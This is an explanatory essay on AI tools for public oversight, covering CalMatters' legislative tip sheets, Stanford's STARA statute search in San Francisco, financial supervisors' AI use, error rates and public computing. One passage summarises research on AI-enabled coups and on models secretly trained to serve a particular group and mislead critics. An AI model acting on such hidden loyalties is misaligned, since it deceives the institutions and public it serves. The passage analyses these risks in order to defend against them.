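Many people who download an open-weight model want to use it to read, search or sort material, not to examine the model itself. Journalists and public bodies now use AI this way to oversee legislatures, city governments and banks, either on their own machines or through a commercial service.

### A newsroom tool for the California legislature

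CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, launched Digital Democracy in April 2024. The free website covers every bill, vote and political donation in California's legislature, and every word of its public hearings. Few newsrooms could follow all of that by hand. *Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet* surveyed 193 journalists, and only 37% felt they had the resources to cover a legislature.

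The system first transcribes video of the hearings. Student workers check the transcripts and match each statement to a speaker, which the AI could not do when the project began. A mistake at this stage could connect a statement to the wrong organisation and its donations. OpenAI's models then read the bills and transcripts and write "tip sheets", which describe possible stories such as an unusual vote. According to JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, the public can search the data but does not see the AI's interpretations. Neil Chase, who runs CalMatters, compares the interpretations to the contents of a reporter's notebook: "They are notes. They are not facts." Reporters discuss the tips with editors before pursuing them.

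The best-known finding is that legislators often kill a bill by not voting, which has the same effect as a "no" but is harder for voters to hold against them. CalMatters (2024) reviewed more than a million votes from five years and found that Democrats, who control the legislature, voted "no" less than 1% of the time. At least 15 bills died in 2023 because members did not vote (CalMatters, 2024). A joint investigation with CBS showed bereaved parents that bills on fentanyl had failed for the same reason. A senator named Umberg told CBS News that the system should "probably" change. The leaders of both chambers did not respond.

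The practice continued. CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting* counted at least 22 bills that failed in 2025 because so many members had not voted. But the coverage did affect one new member, Robert Garcia. After reading about a colleague who had never voted "no", he decided to do so when he disagreed with a bill, and he voted "no" 31 times that year.

It is hard to tell how much of this depended on AI, because an ordinary database can count votes. The language models are more useful for finding something worth counting in thousands of hours of talk, but they can't supply information that the legislature doesn't record. Its website marks absent members the same way as members who chose not to vote. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan missed 299 votes in 2025, but her office said more than 200 of those were excused absences.

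Links between votes and money need similar care. National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* describes a wildfire liability bill that died in a committee whose members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill. That is a good reason to call the members, but it doesn't prove that the money changed a vote, since unions also give to politicians who already agree with them.

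CalMatters has trained more than 60 outside reporters to use the tool and has extended it to Hawaii. In April 2026 it announced a grant of $1.8 million a year for five years to take the tool to more states (CalMatters, 2026).

### How often newsroom tools get things wrong

CalMatters' descriptions of the tip sheets give no error rate, but researchers have tested similar systems. *Using Generative Agents to Create Tip Sheets for Investigative Data Reporting* (2024) evaluated 300 AI-generated tips from five data projects. The analysis behind a tip was generally valid 80–90% of the time, though the AI did much worse on a project with headlines in Hungarian and Russian. In some cases, the AI agent analysing the data warned that the figures might be wrong, but the final tip sheet omitted the warning, which could make a reporter who read only the tip too confident in the figures.

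Errors also occur when reporters use AI to answer questions about a set of documents. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the American dispute over TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported claim. The tools seldom invented names or numbers, and more often went beyond what the documents said. For example, they presented one senator's opinion as fact and asserted that an article was for a general audience when nothing in it indicated this. Such errors are dangerous for journalists because they sound right and checking names and dates won't catch them.

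NotebookLM, which cites its sources, made errors in two of its 15 answers (13%), compared with 40% for each of the other tools. With so few answers, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

Those were models from mid-2025. In July 2026, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in AI news summaries. That sounds reassuring, but it is a rate per sentence. If errors were independent, the chance that a ten-sentence summary contained none would be

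0.828¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. The real share is probably higher, because Hagar and colleagues found that errors cluster in particular answers. An unsupported sentence may also be true. Even so, a reporter can't safely publish such a summary without checking it line by line, and the checking uses up some of the time the tool saved.

### San Francisco's search of its own laws

Lawyers face a similar problem when they need to find every law on a subject. In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only estimate that there were about 3,000. San Francisco's municipal code and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, and city officials did not have a complete list of the city's commissions.

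Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation and Governance Lab (RegLab) built the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, for this kind of search. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. STARA splits a legal code into passages of about 1,000 words and attaches the context needed to understand each one, such as definitions from distant sections. The user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter narrows the set of passages, and the model then judges each remaining one separately and gives reasons that an expert can review.

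Surani and colleagues tested STARA against three lists that people had already compiled. They measured recall, the share of the known items that STARA found, and precision, the share of its results that were relevant.

| Search | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that federal law requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
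| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The precision figures come from hand checks of only 50 results per search. The check of required reports found two errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 14%. The 6,814 sections STARA found could therefore include anywhere from a few dozen mistakes to more than 900. The recall estimate may be too high, because both STARA and earlier researchers used keywords and could have missed the same laws.

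STARA still did far better than the general products in the test. OpenAI's Deep Research found 4.4% of the known crimes. A specialised tool from the legal publisher Westlaw found 7.2% but also listed 121 legal provisions that do not exist. A user can quickly spot an invented law by checking the citation, but an omission is harder to notice because there is nothing to look up.

The work in San Francisco started when one city department wanted to find outdated or duplicated reporting rules, according to Apolitical. The city attorney's office expanded the request to every report the law required from any department. STARA found the requirements, and lawyers consulted the departments about which to keep. BABL AI's *Stanford AI Tool Targets Government “Policy Sludge” in Reform Push* describes the result as a 351-page ordinance to eliminate or merge more than a third of 528 reports. City Attorney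 David Chiu said that without STARA it was "likely a project we would never have undertaken".

AI clearly led to a public proposal here, but the proposal may not strengthen oversight. Some required reports are useless. The Federal Reserve still reports every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, though the government stopped making them for circulation in 2012. But a city council can also learn from a required report that a programme is failing, and the department running that programme may sincerely consider the report a burden. Someone outside the departments should therefore review the list of cuts.

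STARA's search of federal law identified 1,119 reports that should be public under a 2022 law, but the government's website had only 42 of them. Surani and colleagues looked for 55 of the missing reports and found 12 elsewhere online. They don't know whether agencies failed to publish the others or never wrote them, and vague deadlines may explain part of the gap. Congress now has a list of the reports and could ask the agencies about the missing ones.

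### AI in financial supervision

Financial supervisors, the officials who check that banks and insurers are sound and obey the law, also have far more to read than they can manage. For *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) surveyed 42 authorities in early 2025. Those already using generative AI mostly had it summarise, translate or draft documents. Others were building more ambitious tools, such as a system that would read the minutes of a bank's board meetings and measure how much each director dominated the discussion. Another authority used AI to extract and summarise text from auditors' reports on payment companies and sort the companies by how well they complied. Its supervisors use the results to decide which companies to examine next.

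Only one of the 42 authorities had a generative AI tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory task. At the others, using the tools was optional, and the main obstacles to relying on them were inaccurate answers and staff reluctance. These obstacles are related, because an official who penalises a bank has to be able to explain why.

Later surveys differ widely on how many supervisors use AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) asked 130 regulators about all kinds of AI. An S&P Global article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues relies on a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors on generative AI. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) covers only 35 institutions.

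| Survey | Authorities | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prenio | 42 | Using generative AI in supervision | 29% |
| Fernández and colleagues | 148 | Sustained deployment of generative AI | 2% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 | Advanced use of any AI | 20% |
| Central Banking | 35 | Any use of AI | About 75% |

The last figure was 24% a year earlier, so use may be growing fast, but with a sample of 35 the result can change substantially if different institutions reply. The Cambridge survey found the most activity in detecting market abuse, where 22% of regulators were developing or piloting a tool but only 9% had fully deployed one.

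The evidence of benefit is mainly about time saved. Fernández and colleagues, one of whom works for a company that sells technology to supervisors, report that Italy's market regulator cut the time it takes to analyze misleading environmental claims about bonds from four hours to ten minutes. They also report that an unnamed central bank cut a risk review from a week to less than a day. They do not give the number of problems that the faster analysis caught or missed in either case. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of regulators found the value of their AI hard to measure.

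None of these surveys links a tool to a particular fine or to a bank failure that supervisors prevented, possibly because confidentiality means supervisors rarely explain publicly how a case began. Either way, the public has less evidence about this use of AI than about its use for a newspaper story or a draft ordinance.

### If only companies and executives have strong AI

Some people worry that supervised organisations will outpace their supervisors in using AI. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of financial firms reported advanced use of AI, twice the share of regulators that did. Starling Insights reports that CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, warns that this gap may weaken supervision.

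One argument for supervisors using AI is that they may need it to keep up with the volume of reports. Suppose a supervisor can read 1,000 reports a year and banks file 2,000, so it reads half. If AI helps the banks produce 10,000, the supervisor reads only a tenth. A tool that makes reading five times faster would bring the share back to half, provided staff don't spend the saved time investigating false alarms.

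In the 2025 survey, 54% of supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess AI-based tools and models. Officials who have never worked with such a system may not know what to ask a bank about one.

However, a supervisor doesn't need to match all of a bank's technology. The industry's most common uses of AI are mostly routine office work, such as automating internal processes, and a supervisor loses little if a bank has a better customer chatbot. The supervisor can also order the bank to analyse its own model, explain the results and take responsibility for them. A journalist can't do this, so the argument for giving overseers strong AI may apply more to newsrooms than to regulators.

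*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) makes a more drastic version of the argument. In the past, a leader who wanted to seize power illegally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The paper warns that sufficiently capable AI could replace those people. The danger would be greatest if a head of government or a company's leaders had exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

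They therefore want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. For instance, a legislative committee with a model as strong as the president's could search spending records for signs of a secret programme. Courts and inspectors could run similar checks on the matters they oversee. The leader would lose the advantage of being the only one able to analyse everything.

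Giving more institutions access to capable AI also gives more people the means to misuse it. A committee that audits spending doesn't need a model that will attack computer networks, so a government could share analytical ability widely while restricting offensive ability. Ensuring that the institutions are independent of one another is harder. If they all rent the same model, one company can cut them all off. Davidson and colleagues also worry about models with secret loyalties, which someone has trained to covertly serve a particular person or group. Such a model could mislead the president's critics in every institution at once. Using several suppliers would reduce both risks.

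The executive might also control who gets the technology. In 2026 the White House had a large say in which organisations could use Claude Mythos. If a similar arrangement covered a model that a legislature needed to investigate the president, the president's staff could exclude the legislature. A legal right to equivalent access would protect the legislature better than relying on the executive's goodwill.

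### Public computing and public models

Governments could also own some of the technology. The most developed American proposal is the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing, data and software for researchers. In 2023 a federal task force estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years:

$2.6 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $433 million a year

Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, about 185 times as much. A pilot of the resource began in 2024 with contributions from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, so researchers still depended on the industry.

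In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a larger fund of €20 billion for very large computing centres that it calls AI gigafactories. The Commission hopes to attract private investors too, and its main aim is to help European companies and scientists compete. Regulators and newsrooms would need computing time reserved for them to be sure of getting any.

Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published its weights and, unlike most open-weight developers, an account of its training data. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the GLM model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems. Apertus is therefore easier to inspect and cheaper to run, but it isn't a substitute for the best commercial models.

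Many oversight jobs don't require expensive AI. STARA used a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model Llama, and the computing for its search of San Francisco's laws cost about 86 cents. At that price, $1 million would pay for more than a million similar searches. Investigating frontier AI can cost far more. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, free of charge. A modest public budget could give most overseers a useful tool for reading documents, but it would not let the public train a rival to the leading companies' models.

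### Dependence, confidentiality and missing powers

In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models, more than any other supplier's. Most of these regulators oversee banks, not OpenAI, so the conflict of interest is smaller than it was for METR. But 76% of the financial firms also used OpenAI's models. If a bank and its supervisor use the same model, a fault in it could hide a problem from both.

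CalMatters has a closer connection with the industry it covers. Its reporters write about California's attempts to regulate technology companies, and its tip sheets rely on OpenAI's models. Google funded the programme that supported the expansion to Hawaii, and the 2026 grant comes partly from Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI backer and former board member. There is no sign that any of them has influenced a story. But a slanted tip sheet would be hard to detect, because reporters do not see the stories it leaves out. CalMatters could test for this by running the same hearings through a second company's model and comparing the tips.

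Confidentiality is a stronger reason to use one's own machines. Supervisors told Prenio that they widely used public tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek for basic document work. These tools are fine for news articles but risky for a bank's board minutes. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested a cheap alternative in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*. They ran three small open-weight models on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, so the documents never had to leave the laptop.

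One test used 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Scotland. The most reliable model, Alibaba's Qwen 3, supported 98% of its claims with a passage from the documents, and every citation in its initial reports led to a real passage. But when it combined those reports into a summary, it added two serious fabrications and a false citation. An OpenAI model did well on the golf course documents but badly on a collection about AI and the environment, where it mixed in facts it had apparently learned in training. A third model ran out of memory on the golf course documents. A complete search took two or three hours, which is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for a reporter on deadline.

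AI doesn't help much when an overseer lacks information or authority. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Just 5% collect data on bias in firms' models. An authority can't use AI to analyse data it hasn't collected, and some authorities may need new legal powers to collect it.

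AI can ease staff shortages by taking over some reading, but 47% of the regulators in the Cambridge survey named a lack of talent as an obstacle to adopting it. Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues found in *Making Suptech Work* that authorities with plans covering the whole institution used about 20 more technological tools than others did. Planning may not have caused the difference, since a well-funded authority can afford both planners and tools. Poorer authorities are already behind. In developing and emerging economies, 9% of regulators were expanding their use of AI beyond pilots, compared with 31% in advanced economies.

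### Oversight with and without AI

None of these studies measures whether overseers hold anyone to account more effectively with AI than without it. The closest is a small test in San Francisco, in which two city employees spent about two hours searching part of the city's laws for commissions. One found 21 of the 35 commissions already known to be there, and the other found 30. The AI tool STARA searched all the city's laws and resolutions in 20 minutes and found every known commission. Surani and colleagues estimate that the full search would have taken a person 8.5 to 13 hours and cost about $3,000. They put the cost of STARA's search at 86 cents, which excludes the cost of building the tool, checking its results and removing duplicates.

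That test compares searches, so it doesn't show whether AI improves oversight. A fair trial would give AI to some inspectors or reporters and not to others, then compare the real problems each group found, the false leads they pursued and what the responsible institutions did about the findings. Counting stories or alerts alone would favour a tool that produced many weak ones.

CalMatters' expansion of Digital Democracy to more states is a good opportunity to measure the tool's effect. If several states are ready for it at about the same time, the newsroom could choose at random which gets it first. Researchers could then compare reporting and voting between the early states and those still waiting. Without such a comparison, the tool's effect will be hard to separate from that of the extra reporters, money and attention that come with it.
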